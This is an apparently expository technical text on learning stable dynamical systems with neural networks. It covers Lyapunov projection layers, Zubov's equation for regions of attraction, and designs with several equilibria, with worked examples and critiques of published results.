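Suppose V = |x|², α = 1, the state is x = (1, 0) and the nominal velocity is f̂ = (1, 1). Then V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0), so ∇V·f̂ + αV = 2 + 1 = 3 and |∇V|² = 4. Subtracting the correction (2, 0) × 3/4 = (1.5, 0) gives the new velocity (−0.5, 1). V now changes at the rate 2 × (−0.5) = −1, which is exactly −αV. The second component, which is tangent to the level set of V, stays at 1. A nominal velocity of (−2, 1) would be unchanged, because it already lowers V at a rate of 4, above the required 1.

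*Scalable and Efficient Continual Learning from Demonstration* (Auddy, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) uses the layer in a robot that learns a sequence of motions, but its printed formula has αV outside the ReLU. This version still guarantees the decrease, since ∇V·f is at most −αV, but it is no longer a projection because it also alters velocities that need no correction. In the example above, it would turn (−2, 1) into (−2.5, 1).

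### Training V together with the dynamics

A fixed V can make the model wrong. The damped spring from the first section, with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂, has the velocity (0, −1) at the state (1, 0). With V = |x|² and α = 1, the layer changes this to (−0.5, −1), so the position x₁ changes even though x₂, which should equal its rate of change, is zero. With V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² and α = 0.55, the layer leaves the true velocity unchanged at every state. Manek and Kolter therefore train both networks on the same prediction loss, so that V is also fitted to the data.

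That loss trains the two networks differently. Where the correction is inactive, the output equals f̂, so the loss has no gradient with respect to V. Where it is active, the output's component along ∇V is −αV/|∇V| regardless of f̂, so only a change in V can improve that component. The rest of the output still depends on f̂.

The user chooses the rate α, and too high a value makes an accurate fit impossible. If V lies between two positive multiples of |x|², the model's distance to the origin has to shrink at least as fast as a multiple of e^(−αt/2). The system dx/dt = −0.01x decays more slowly than that for any α above 0.02, so no choice of weights can reproduce it.

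### The theorem and its proof

Manek and Kolter state that for any networks with bounded weights, the corrected system is globally exponentially stable at the origin. Their V satisfies ε|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ M|x|² for some constant M. Taking the dot product of ∇V with the corrected velocity gives

∇V·f = ∇V·f̂ − ReLU(∇V·f̂ + αV) ≤ −αV,

so the exponential-stability proof from the first section applies, with ε and M as its two constants:

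|x(t)| ≤ √(M/ε) |x(0)| e^(−αt/2).

The square root, which the printed theorem omits, matters to anyone who uses the constant. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, give the correct bound and use it to decide how far ahead to simulate a robot's motion when checking for collisions. To be sure of coming within a distance η of the target, they simulate for

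(2/α) ln(√(M/ε) |x(0)|/η)

time units. With M/ε = 100 and α = 1, leaving out the square root would lengthen every simulation by 4.6 time units.

The proof assumes that ∇V is nonzero away from the origin, that the differential equation has solutions, and that the origin is an equilibrium. The previous section showed that the first assumption can fail for the warped version of V. The other two can fail even for the convex version, because the construction does not constrain f̂ at the origin.

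### The original experiments

Manek and Kolter first applied the layer to untrained networks in two dimensions. The nominal model and the convex network for V each had two hidden layers of 100 units, with PyTorch's default random weights. The nominal field had no particular structure, while the corrected one flowed towards the origin along curved paths.

Their quantitative test used damped pendulums with one to eight rigid links. The state holds an angle and an angular velocity for each link, so the eight-link pendulum has 16 dimensions. The nominal model had two hidden layers of 100 units, and V had two of 60. The baseline was a network without the projection. For the single pendulum, the stable model predicted the motion accurately over long runs. In runs of about 1,000 steps with eight links, both models' errors grew at first, but the stable model's error eventually shrank while the baseline's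 kept growing.

The late improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real pendulum and the stable model both come to rest at the same point. The distance between them must eventually shrink, even if the model gets the swinging wrong. A model that moved straight to the rest position would show the same late decline in error. The error during the early swings is a better measure of how well the model learned the dynamics, and during those swings both models' errors grew with time. The real system contracts because damping removes energy, although Manek and Kolter attribute the contraction to conservation of energy.

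The pendulum also doesn't fit the theorem's description, because a real pendulum can balance upright, where its state-space velocity is zero. The model must decrease V at that state, so the velocity it predicts there must have magnitude at least αV/|∇V|.

In a further experiment, Manek and Kolter generated video textures, which are clips of repetitive motion. They used a variational autoencoder to compress each frame into a 320-dimensional code and decode codes back into frames. They trained it jointly with the stable model on pairs of successive frames, penalising errors in reconstructing the current frame and predicting the next. To generate a video, they started from the code of a single frame, integrated the dynamics and decoded the resulting path. The stable model kept producing realistic frames over long runs. When they used an ordinary network instead, the codes soon diverged and the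 video froze into a static image.

The comparison consists of sample clips, with no error measure. A clip from the stable model must eventually stop moving, because every path of codes converges to the origin. In the printed training loss, f(z) is the next code, but in the theorem it is a velocity, so the guarantee does not apply to the map in the loss.

### The velocity at the target

At the origin, V and ∇V are both zero, so the correction formula becomes 0/0. Boetius and colleagues set the correction to zero there by convention, which gives f(0) = f̂(0). They point out that the original method doesn't ensure that f̂(0) is zero. If f̂(0) is nonzero, the origin is not an equilibrium, so it cannot be a stable one.

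The simplest case is a nominal model with the constant velocity (1, 0), again with V = |x|² and α = 1. Inside a disc of radius 1 centred on (−1, 0), this velocity already lowers V fast enough, and the layer keeps it. Elsewhere, for a state at distance r from the origin and angle θ from the positive x₁-axis, the corrected velocity is

f = (sin²θ, −sin θ cos θ) − (r/2)(cos θ, sin θ).

As r shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes, and the limit of the first depends on the direction of approach. The limit is (0, 0) along the positive x₁-axis, (½, −½) along the 45° line and (1, 0) along the negative x₁-axis, so no choice of f(0) can make the field continuous at the origin.

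With f(0) = (1, 0), no ordinary solution starts at the origin. V would start at zero along such a solution and could never rise, so the state would have to stay at the origin. Its velocity would then be zero, but the equation sets the velocity there to (1, 0).

Setting f(0) = 0 by hand would provide the missing solution but not remove the jump, which can affect a numerical solver before it reaches the origin. At the state (0, 0.001), the corrected velocity is (1, −0.0005). Euler's method follows the current velocity for a fixed time, so one step of length 0.01 leads to about (0.01, 0.001). The state is now ten times as far from the target, and V is about 100 times as large, although V decreases along every exact solution.

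Boetius and colleagues saw the effects in practice. Some training runs aborted because of numerical instability, and in others the equilibrium seemed to drift. The problem can also go unnoticed if f̂ happens to learn a velocity close to zero at the target. Boetius and colleagues also found the same flaw in two later robot-learning methods, one of them by Auddy and colleagues.

Their fix is to build the nominal model from an unrestricted network h as

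f̂(x) = h(x) − h(x_e),

where x_e is the target. In the example, this turns the constant velocity into zero everywhere, and the layer then returns f = −x/2, a smooth field that converges to the origin. The subtraction costs little accuracy. Harting and colleagues use the same device and show that if the true field is zero at the target, the subtraction at most doubles the largest error of h.

It does not fix false critical points of V elsewhere. Boetius and colleagues also leave the nominal velocity unchanged at those points, where V cannot decrease. The previous section showed that their V can have such points, so their stability theorem still needs a different V.

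### Training cost and results on robot motions

The layer's output contains ∇V, so differentiating a loss on that output requires second derivatives of V. When Boetius and colleagues computed the gradient of a solution with 100 time steps on a desktop processor, the computation took a median of 0.18 seconds for the nominal model alone and 0.85 seconds for the corrected one.

They therefore postpone the projection for as long as possible, and train in three stages:

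1. They fit the nominal model to velocities estimated from the demonstrations, and then to the trajectories themselves. To save time they split each trajectory into short fragments and penalise gaps between the end of one fragment and the start of the next.
2. They train V to decrease along the demonstrations and along the nominal model's own solutions.
3. They assemble the corrected model and fine-tune it on the demonstrations.

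The third stage mainly smooths out kinks that the projection introduces. On five handwriting shapes, transferred to the space of three-dimensional orientations, the median training time was 135 seconds, compared with 364 seconds for training the full model from random weights. The median speed-up, which need not equal the ratio of these two medians, was only 1.99. The median losses were 0.11 and 0.14, with overlapping ranges, so the faster training did not visibly reduce accuracy.

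On the same shapes, the method's root-mean-square distance from the demonstrations was between 0.10 and 0.33 with one of three solvers, compared with 0.93 to 1.39 for an earlier method based on Gaussian mixtures. Boetius and colleagues built this version of the dataset themselves, to make the trajectories cover more of the curved space, and they report errors on the training data. In a separate, qualitative test of generalisation, a robot arm learned from 20 demonstrations to put a lying book upright on a shelf, and succeeded from starting poses outside the demonstrations.

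The most accurate solver did not give the most accurate models. Boetius and colleagues suggest that the networks learn to compensate for the errors of less accurate solvers. However, the stability proof applies to exact solutions of the learned equation. If training has adapted the vector field to a particular solver and step size, the proof does not cover the numerical solutions that fit the data.

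### Lipschitz continuity near the target

A differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting state if its vector field is locally Lipschitz. Harting and colleagues observe that the factor ∇V/|∇V|² in the correction diverges near the equilibrium. They conclude that the projected field is not locally Lipschitz and that the equation is therefore not well posed. Their conclusion is correct for the original layer whenever f̂(0) ≠ 0, and the field is then also discontinuous. But the diverging factor is not enough to prove the conclusion in general, because it multiplies a ReLU term that goes to zero.

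Suppose that near the target

- f̂(0) = 0 and f̂ has Lipschitz constant L;
- ∇V has Lipschitz constant K;
- |∇V(x)| ≥ m|x| for some m > 0.

Let n = ∇V/|∇V| be the direction of the gradient. The correction is then n·ReLU(s), with s = n·f̂ + αV/|∇V|. The only danger comes from n, which can turn quickly near the origin. For two states x and y with |x| ≥ |y| > 0,

|n(x) − n(y)| ≤ 2|∇V(x) − ∇V(y)|/|∇V(x)| ≤ (2K/m)|x − y|/|x|.

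This bound blows up as |x| shrinks. But the difference of directions is always multiplied by f̂(y) or s(y), and both are at most a constant times |y|. Since |y|/|x| ≤ 1, the small denominator cancels. A similar cancellation handles V/|∇V|, because V is at most ½K|x|². With κ = K/m, adding up the terms shows that the corrected field is Lipschitz near the target, with a constant of at most

(2 + 4κ)L + (κ + 1.5κ²)α.

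For V = |x|², κ is 1 and the constant is at most 6L + 2.5α. So the fix by Boetius and colleagues restores Lipschitz continuity, provided that V has the required gradient. Manek and Kolter's convex V meets this condition with m = 2ε if its activations are smooth enough. The squared norm of a bi-Lipschitz network with a Lipschitz Jacobian also meets it. However, a very small ε can make κ large and allow the field to be steep. Harting and colleagues prove a comparable result for their own layer, which prescribes the rate of decrease exactly and is covered in the next section. Their conditions keep the ratio |f̂|/|∇V| bounded near the target.

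Without the gradient condition, the corrected velocity can fail to be Lipschitz near the origin. For example, let V = x₁⁴ + x₂², whose gradient shrinks like |x₁|³ along the x₁-axis, with f̂ = (x₁, 0) and α = 1. Between the states (δ, 0) and (δ, 2δ³), the direction of ∇V turns by 45° and the corrected velocity changes by about 0.88δ. The states are only 2δ³ apart, so the velocity changes by about 0.44/δ² per unit of distance, which is 44 at δ = 0.1 and 4,400 at δ = 0.01. As the previous section showed, some non-hyperbolic equilibria require flat functions like this one, so the condition excludes systems that the layer could otherwise represent.

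Even in this example, the equation is well posed forwards in time. The field is locally Lipschitz away from the origin and continuous at the origin, so a solution exists from every state and is unique until it reaches the origin. It then stays there, because V cannot rise above zero. The loss of Lipschitz continuity makes the field harder to integrate numerically, but it does not prevent solutions from existing, as the jump caused by a nonzero f̂(0) does.

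### General constraint layers and what they can approximate

If V is a Lyapunov function of the true system with rate α, the projection cannot increase the velocity error at any state, even though forcing a network to obey a constraint might in general prevent it from fitting the data. The true velocity then lies in the half-space, so moving a nominal velocity from outside the half-space to the nearest point on its boundary brings it closer to the true one.

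Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this idea to several constraints of the form b₁(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ b₂(x) on a network's output y. Their formula is

f̂ + A⁺[ReLU(b₁ − Af̂) − ReLU(Af̂ − b₂)],

where A⁺ = A′(AA′)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of A. With one row, A = ∇V′, and only an upper limit, it reduces to Manek and Kolter's correction. With several rows it no longer finds the nearest admissible point. It moves the output to the boundary of each violated constraint while leaving the values of the satisfied ones unchanged, which avoids running an optimiser for every input.

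Min and Azizan prove that the constrained networks can approximate every continuous function that satisfies the constraints, on any closed, bounded domain. In one test, they fitted a function that had to avoid certain regions, using 50 points from the middle of its domain. The constrained network's mean squared error over the whole domain was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty on violations. The maximum violation was 3.70 for the penalised network and 3.16 for the plain one. The penalty applied only at the training points, but the test included inputs outside their range.

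The theorem does not apply directly to learned dynamics. It requires the rows of A to be linearly independent, which for a single row means ∇V ≠ 0, and Harting and colleagues note that this condition fails at the equilibrium. They add that the theorem assumes the constraints are known, whereas here V must be learned too.

An approximate V is enough if there is some slack. Suppose that the true field f satisfies |f(x)| ≤ L|x| and has a Lyapunov function V ≥ c₁|x|² that decreases at a rate α′ > α. Let V̂ be the learned function, with V̂(0) = 0 and a gradient within η|x| of ∇V. Then V̂ differs from V by at most ½η|x|², and

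∇V̂·f + αV̂ ≤ −(α′ − α)c₁|x|² + η(L + α/2)|x|².

For small enough η, the right-hand side is never positive, so the true velocity satisfies the learned constraint at every state. Projecting a nominal model that is close to f therefore leaves it at least as close. As the previous section described, Jongeneel proved that invertible networks can provide such a V̂ on bounded regions when the equilibrium is hyperbolic and globally asymptotically stable. If α is small enough, the projection does not prevent the model from fitting the true field for those systems.

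*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on the rows of A. Its layer computes a candidate point for every subset of constraints whose size is at most the output dimension, then picks the candidate nearest to the nominal output among those that satisfy every constraint. A second network can shift each candidate along the boundary. With m constraints, there can be as many as 2^m − 1 candidates. The approximation theorem assumes only that the constraints are continuous and that some output satisfies them all.

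Those assumptions hold for the decrease condition even at the target, where it becomes 0 ≤ 0. But they also hold in the example with constant nominal velocity, where the layer without the extra shift produces the same jump. The theorem guarantees admissible values close to a given function, but not a vector field whose differential equation has solutions, so a learned model still needs the conditions at the target.

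Other recent layers allow curved constraints. *SOC-Net* (Oh, Min and colleagues, 2026) handles second-order cone constraints of the form |Ay + b| ≤ c·y + d. A decrease condition takes this form if it must hold despite a velocity error that can grow in proportion to the speed. Provided that the constraints don't conflict in a certain sense, the layer needs either a closed formula or the root of one scalar equation per constraint. Its output still satisfies the constraints if the root search stops early. The paper's approximation theorem requires the matrix that describes the constraints to have constant rank. For an ordinary decrease condition, this rank drops from one to zero at the target, so the theorem applies only to regions that exclude the target.

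For general convex constraints, *Pinet* (2025) uses an iterative method that splits the admissible set into two sets that are each easy to project onto. Oh and colleagues point out that this method ensures feasibility only once it has converged. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) proves an approximation theorem for projections that measure distance with a weighted norm. Weights would be useful for mechanical systems, where the ordinary distance adds squared changes in velocity to squared changes in acceleration, so the result depends on the units.

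Nearest-point projection also sends many nominal outputs to the same boundary point, which loses part of the training gradient. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) avoids this with a layer that maps the whole output space one-to-one onto the interior of the admissible set. Outputs can approach the boundary but not reach it, but a network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function with values in the set.

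Each of these layers needs at least one output that satisfies all its constraints. A decrease condition alone can always be satisfied when ∇V ≠ 0, but a second constraint can conflict with it. Suppose a robot touches an obstacle at a point where ∇V points straight away from the obstacle. Lowering V then means moving into the obstacle, so no velocity is both safe and stabilising. When the motion model has no built-in stability, Vats and colleagues handle such conflicts by penalising violations of the decrease condition rather than forbidding them, while keeping the safety constraint strict.

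## Stable equilibria with a bounded region of attraction

The projection layer from the previous section makes the origin attract every state. This is wrong for dx/dt = −x + x³, where the origin attracts only the states between −1 and 1. With V = x², the decrease condition at a positive x is 2x·f̂(x) ≤ −αx², so f̂(x) can be at most −αx/2. At x = 1 the true velocity is zero, but the model's is at most −α/2. At x = 1.5 the true velocity is +1.875, but the model's must still be negative. Neither more data nor a different V can fix this, because states beyond 1 move away from the origin in the true system and towards it in the model.

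### The error at the boundary

In several dimensions, the boundary of the region of attraction consists of whole trajectories, so a state that starts on it stays on it. Harting and colleagues use this fact to estimate the misfit. If V has the same value all along the boundary, the true velocity there satisfies ∇V·f = 0, and an accurate nominal model f̂₀ nearly satisfies it too. The standard projection still makes V fall at the rate αV, which takes a correction of length about

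αV/|∇V|.

This error is small only where V is very steep compared with its value.

The error remains even if V varies along the boundary. Suppose the boundary is a closed orbit. V returns to its starting value after each turn, so at some state on the orbit its true rate of change is not negative. The modelled rate there is at most −αV, so the two rates differ by at least αV, and the true and modelled velocities differ by at least αV/|∇V|.

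The difficulty starts inside the region. Suppose V falls at the rate αV along the true trajectories, so the projection has nothing to correct. If the trajectory from x takes time T to reach a small sphere around the origin, V(x) is at least e^(αT) times the lowest value of V on that sphere. T grows without bound as x approaches the boundary, so V must too. In the example with α = 2, the function V = x²/(1 − x²) meets the condition exactly and is infinite at ±1. The networks described so far cannot meet the condition throughout the region, because they give a finite V at every state.

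### Zubov's equation

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a way to work with such functions. Choose a cost q(x) that is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, and add it up along the trajectory that starts at x:

U(x) = ∫₀^∞ q(x(t)) dt.

U is the integral of q over the rest of the trajectory, so dU/dt = −q(x). If the trajectory never converges to the origin, the integral grows without bound and U is infinite. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, prove that U is finite exactly on the region of attraction and tends to infinity at the boundary. Their result requires that q stay above some positive value outside every ball around the origin, and that U be finite near the origin and continuous there. The second condition fails for dx/dt = −x³ with q = x², because q shrinks only like 1/t along a trajectory, so the integral diverges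 from every starting state except zero. If the origin is exponentially stable, any Lipschitz q gives a finite U near it.

Vannelli and Vidyasagar studied functions of this kind in 1985 under the name of maximal Lyapunov functions. To avoid infinite values, one can squash U into the range from 0 to 1. With W = 1 − e^(−U), the chain rule gives

∇W·f = −q(x)(1 − W),

which is Zubov's equation. With V = tanh U it gives the variant

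∇V·f = −q(x)(1 − V²).

Both functions equal 1 on the boundary. The right-hand sides vanish there, so the equations let V stay constant along the boundary trajectories.

In one dimension the equation can be solved by hand. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and q = x², the condition dU/dt = −q reads U′(x)(−x + x³) = −x². Hence U′ = x/(1 − x²), and integrating from zero gives

U = −½ ln(1 − x²).

This is infinite at ±1, as it should be. The squashed versions, 1 − √(1 − x²) and x²/(2 − x²), both reach 1 exactly at ±1. Doubling the cost doubles U, and 1 − e^(−U) then becomes x². So V = x², which gave the exact region of attraction in the first section, solves Zubov's equation.

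In more than one dimension, Zubov's equation is a partial differential equation and rarely has an explicit solution. A numerical method also has to impose W(0) = 0, because the constant function W = 1 satisfies the equation for any f.

### The Zubov projection layer

Harting and colleagues avoid solving the equation. They choose V and then alter the vector field until the equation holds. Let n = ∇V/|∇V| be the direction in which V rises fastest. The layer first removes the component of the nominal velocity along n, leaving f̂₀ − n(n·f̂₀). This remainder is tangent to the level set of V. The layer then puts back a component of the prescribed size −ω(1 − V²), where ω is another network, positive everywhere except at the origin:

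f̂ = f̂₀ − n(n·f̂₀) − nω(1 − V²).

Taking the dot product with ∇V gives

∇V·f̂ = −|∇V|ω(1 − V²),

which is the tanh variant of Zubov's equation with the cost q = |∇V|ω.

Take V = ½|x|², ω = |x| and a nominal velocity of (1, 1) at three states:

| State | V | Tangential part | Part put back | New velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | (−0.75, 0) | (−0.75, 1) |
| (√2, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
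| (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 1) | (6, 0) | (6, 1) |

The state moves inwards where V < 1, along the circle where V = 1, and outwards where V > 1. The half-space projection leaves a nominal velocity unchanged if it already lowers V fast enough, whereas this layer always replaces the component along the gradient. In one dimension, that component is the whole velocity. With V = x² and ω = |x|/(1 + x²), the layer returns −x + x³ on the entire line, so the same V that caused an error of at least α/2 at x = 1 now allows an exact fit.

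The set where V < 1 is exactly the model's region of attraction, for two reasons:

- If V starts below 1, it falls at every state except the origin. The trajectory stays in the set, and V can level off only at zero, so the state converges to the origin.
- If V starts at 1 or above, its rate of change is |∇V|ω(V² − 1), which is never negative. V stays at 1 or above, so the state can never approach the origin, where V is zero.

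The first half requires the set V < 1 to be bounded. Otherwise the state could escape to infinity while V falls, as in an earlier section's example. Harting and colleagues' general conditions on V do not include boundedness, but their implementation ensures it by using a PLNet, which is the squared norm of a bi-Lipschitz network and so grows at least quadratically.

The argument also works only if solutions exist and are unique. To ensure this, Harting and colleagues require f̂₀, ω and ∇V to be locally Lipschitz, f̂₀ to vanish at the origin, and the ratios |f̂₀|/|∇V| and ω/|∇V| to stay bounded near it. The equilibrium is exponentially stable if, in addition, V lies between two positive multiples of |x|² near the origin and ω|∇V| is at least a positive multiple of |x|².

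### What the layer can approximate

The approximation theorem applies when the true field f is continuously differentiable, and three times continuously differentiable near the origin. The origin must also be an equilibrium at which every eigenvalue of the linearisation has a negative real part, which excludes dx/dt = −x³. Under these conditions, the layer can approximate f arbitrarily closely on any closed, bounded set inside the true region of attraction.

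The proof needs a V and an ω for which the layer leaves f unchanged. Harting and colleagues take V = tanh U with the cost |x|², and ω = |x|²/|∇V|. It remains to show that small errors in the three networks cause only a small error in the output. The difficulty is again the direction n near the origin, where the denominator |∇V| is small. Much as in the previous section's Lipschitz argument, another factor cancels this denominator. Here that factor is |f|, which shrinks in proportion to |x|, as |∇V| does.

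The theorem assumes that the networks can approximate every admissible f̂₀, V and ω. Harting and colleagues show this for f̂₀, but it remains an open question for their V and ω networks. The theorem also does not cover the boundary of the region of attraction or anything beyond it, so the model's region could still extend too far.

If a trajectory starts outside the model's region of attraction, at a point where V > 1, then V increases along it. On any bounded region, V increases at no less than some positive rate, so the trajectory eventually leaves every bounded region permanently. This behavior matches dx/dt = −x + x³, but not a system with a second attractor.

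### Learning the region from trajectories

Harting and colleagues first fit the nominal model and then train all three networks together. The trajectory loss counts only starting states with V < 1, so by itself it would reward shrinking the set of such states. An entry penalty prevents this by lowering V at states outside the set whose observed trajectories later enter it, as every trajectory that converges to the origin eventually must, however small the set is. An escape penalty raises V at states inside the set whose trajectories leave it.

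Both penalties vanish when the set equals the true region of attraction, but they also vanish when the set covers the whole data region. In that case only the trajectory loss penalizes the oversized set, since the model cannot reproduce diverging trajectories that start inside its own region of attraction.

The experiments use three simulated systems with two variables. Two are the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator,

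dx₁/dt = −x₂, dx₂/dt = x₁ − μ(1 − x₁²)x₂,

with μ = 1 and μ = 3. Its region of attraction ends at a closed orbit. The third is a model of two connected power generators. For the region of attraction, the baseline is a sum-of-squares method, which uses convex optimisation to find a polynomial Lyapunov function of degree 6. For the motion inside the learned region, the baselines are Manek and Kolter's globally stable model and the model of Cheng, Wang and Manchester, which builds the dynamics from an energy function and a damping term.

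| | Van der Pol, μ = 1 | Van der Pol, μ = 3 | Power system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region accuracy, Zubov layer | 0.988 | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| Region accuracy, sum of squares | 0.933 | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Mean trajectory error, Zubov layer | 0.018 | 0.524 | 0.162 |
| Mean trajectory error, Manek and Kolter | 0.603 | 0.571 | 0.075 |
| Mean trajectory error, Cheng and colleagues | 2.920 | 22.243 | 0.083 |

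Region accuracy is the share of test states that a method correctly classifies as converging or not, and the trajectory errors are relative. At μ = 3, the layer's mean error is only slightly lower than that of Manek and Kolter's model, but its median error is 0.078 against 0.653, so a minority of badly modelled trajectories dominates its mean. On the power system, the globally stable model is more accurate, with a median error of 0.002 against 0.014. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to this vector field would make it globally stable, so the global constraint does little harm there.

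The learned region is exact for the model but only an estimate for the true system. For the power system, 3.3% of the test states that the layer placed inside the region did not converge in the true system. The sum-of-squares method made no such errors, but it needs the system's equations, and for the power system it used a Taylor expansion of them.

### Approximating a maximal Lyapunov function for a known system

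When f is known, V alone has to be learned, and there are stronger approximation results. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, starts from a function V_p that is already known to be a Lyapunov function near the origin. The anchored network multiplies it by a learned factor:

H(x) = V_p(x)·e^(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is an ordinary tanh network. H is positive away from the origin for any weights. Its rate of change is the same exponential factor times

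∇V_p·f + V_p ∇N·f.

Near the origin, the second term is smaller than the first by a factor proportional to |x|. H therefore decreases on some ball around the origin for any weights, so approximation errors cannot exceed the decrease there.

The method requires the lowest-order terms of f at the origin to form a homogeneous field (one that scales as a fixed power of distance) that is itself asymptotically stable. The system dx/dt = −x³ meets this condition, but Jongeneel's non-hyperbolic example from an earlier section does not, because its leading part, dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 0, is not asymptotically stable. Liu proves that anchored networks can approximate a maximal Lyapunov function and its gradient on any sublevel set of that function. A sequence of these networks gives certified regions that grow to fill the whole region of attraction.

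The choice of cost matters if the region of attraction is unbounded. For dx/dt = −x − x⁵, Liu shows that the cost x² gives U = ½ arctan(x²), which levels off at π/4 even though the origin attracts the whole line. Harting and colleagues' target function uses this cost, so for this system it never exceeds tanh(π/4), or about 0.66, and is not maximal in the usual sense. Their approximation theorem still holds because it concerns only bounded sets. Liu avoids the problem by using a cost that grows at least like 1 + |f|² away from the origin.

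For the power system, Liu verified that W = tanh H decreases on the set W ≤ 0.7059. The solver dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and the neural-network verifier α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on one graphics processor. Another test added outward-pushing terms to the cubic system that Liu and Fitzsimmons showed has no polynomial Lyapunov function, and the verified level was only 0.04154. A level near 1 would be needed to capture almost all of the region of attraction, though the levels are not fractions of its area. For a ten-variable system, Liu checked about a million random points and found no violation in the candidate region, but did not obtain a proof.

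The Zubov layer needs a V with no critical point away from the origin. The learned factor in H can create such a point, so anchored networks alone do not fill the gap in Harting and colleagues' theorem.

Training can also target Zubov's equation directly. Liu and colleagues penalise a network according to how much it violates the equation. In many of their examples, the level they could verify was well below 1. Akhtar and Barreau do the same for rotating bodies and learn the cost along with V. Their construction excludes rotations by exactly 180 degrees, where the coordinates are not unique.

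Neither approach bounds the error that remains with finite data. In *Data-Driven Domain of Attraction Estimation via Convergent Koopman–Zubov Approximation*, Tang (2026) makes this objection to neural methods, including Harting and colleagues', and adds that their non-convex training may give inconsistent results. Tang instead estimates a linear operator that moves a function one time step along the trajectories and discounts it by the accumulated cost. Applying the operator repeatedly to the constant function 1 gives, in the limit, a function that is positive exactly on the region of attraction. The estimate comes from a least-squares formula and needs only pairs of successive states. Its error is at most a multiple of |x|, and the multiple shrinks as the samples fill the space. The method requires exponential stability and does not produce a stable model of the motion.

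The cost can also encode safety. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation* (2025) uses a cost that grows without bound near an unsafe set, fast enough that any trajectory reaching the set accumulates infinite cost. U is then finite only for states that reach the origin safely.

### Several stable equilibria

If a continuous vector field has two asymptotically stable equilibria, some states converge to neither. The two regions of attraction are open and do not overlap, and two such sets cannot fill a connected space. If a smooth V is zero at both equilibria and positive elsewhere, the decrease condition must therefore fail somewhere, typically at a saddle of V between the two minima.

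Kojima and Okamoto (2022), in *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics*, use a V with a crease instead. For a system with stable points at −1 and 1, they fix V = min((x − 1)², (x + 1)²), and the trained model recovered both points. The crease at zero determines in advance where the two regions meet. It can also force a jump in the velocity. Under the decrease condition dV/dt ≤ −αV, the velocity would have to be at least α/2 just to the right of zero and at most −α/2 just to the left. (Kojima and Okamoto use a related inequality that also limits the response to inputs.)

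Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar (2024), in *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs*, keep V smooth and change the correction. Let L = ∇V·f̂₀ + αV be the amount by which the nominal velocity violates the decrease condition. When L is at least 1/s, for a chosen constant s, they add

−(L∇V + εf̂₀)/(|∇V|² + ε)

to the nominal velocity, with a small ε > 0. For smaller violations the correction fades to zero. Where ∇V is zero and αV is at least 1/s, the correction is −f̂₀, so the state stops instead of having an undefined velocity.

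Their theorem guarantees convergence only to the set where V ≤ 1/(sα), together with any unwanted critical points. In their handwriting experiments, s = 20 and α = 0.001 make this threshold 50. Since training determines the scale of V, the theorem alone does not show that trajectories end near a target. At a target, L is zero, so the velocity is f̂₀, which the formula does not force to be zero.

To learn two handwriting shapes with different endpoints, Sochopoulos and colleagues blended two convex networks with a steep sigmoid. The theorem requires V to be zero at both endpoints, but a sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so this V is not exactly zero at either. The generated trajectories still went to the correct endpoints, with some loss of accuracy. In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a cube at an unknown position, given a single image. The model had five attractors, and V was the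 product of five convex networks. The robot succeeded in about 91% of 1,000 trials after training on 120 demonstrations, and in about 74% after training on six. When it failed, it still approached an attractor but missed the cube.

*Stable Neural Flows* (2020) uses a simpler design, in which the state follows the negative gradient of a learned energy, dx/dt = −∇E(x). Each strict local minimum of E is then a stable equilibrium if no other critical point lies close to it, and E can have any number of these minima. But the Jacobian of such a field is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and trajectories cannot spiral into an equilibrium as they do in a damped spring. E also has to grow at infinity, because a lower bound alone does not keep trajectories bounded. With E = e^(−x), for example, x increases without bound.

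These designs with several minima do not, in general, describe each equilibrium's region of attraction explicitly, as Harting and colleagues point out. Nor does the design that Griss Salas and King (2026), in *Data-driven discovery and control of multistable nonlinear systems and hysteresis*, propose, which dispenses with V. They write the velocity as

f(x)(x − g(x, u)),

multiplied component by component, where u is a control input, every component of f is negative, and g takes values in a bounded convex set. Each component of the state moves towards a target that itself depends on the state. The equilibria are the solutions of x = g(x, u), and the user does not have to know their number in advance. In one dimension, an equilibrium is exponentially stable exactly when the slope of g there is below 1. For dx/dt = x − x³, for example, one can take f = −1 and g = 2x − x³. The slope is −1 at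 the equilibria ±1 and 2 at zero, so the outer two are stable and the middle one is not.

Griss Salas and King state that the construction guarantees stable trajectories throughout the set. In one dimension, a trajectory that stays in a bounded interval does converge to an equilibrium. In more dimensions the form keeps trajectories inside a box but does not make them settle. On the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2, the system

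dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − |x|²) − x₂, dx₂/dt = x₂(1 − |x|²) + x₁

has the required form, with both components of f equal to −20. Its only equilibrium is the origin, which is unstable, and every other trajectory approaches the unit circle and keeps going round it.

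## LaSalle's invariance principle

A damped pendulum comes to rest, but Lyapunov's direct method cannot prove this from its energy. Let θ be the angle from the hanging position and ω the angular velocity. With mass, length and gravity set to 1 and a friction coefficient c > 0, the equations are

dθ/dt = ω, dω/dt = −sin θ − cω.

The energy V = ½ω² + 1 − cos θ has the derivative

dV/dt = ω(−sin θ − cω) + ω sin θ = −cω².

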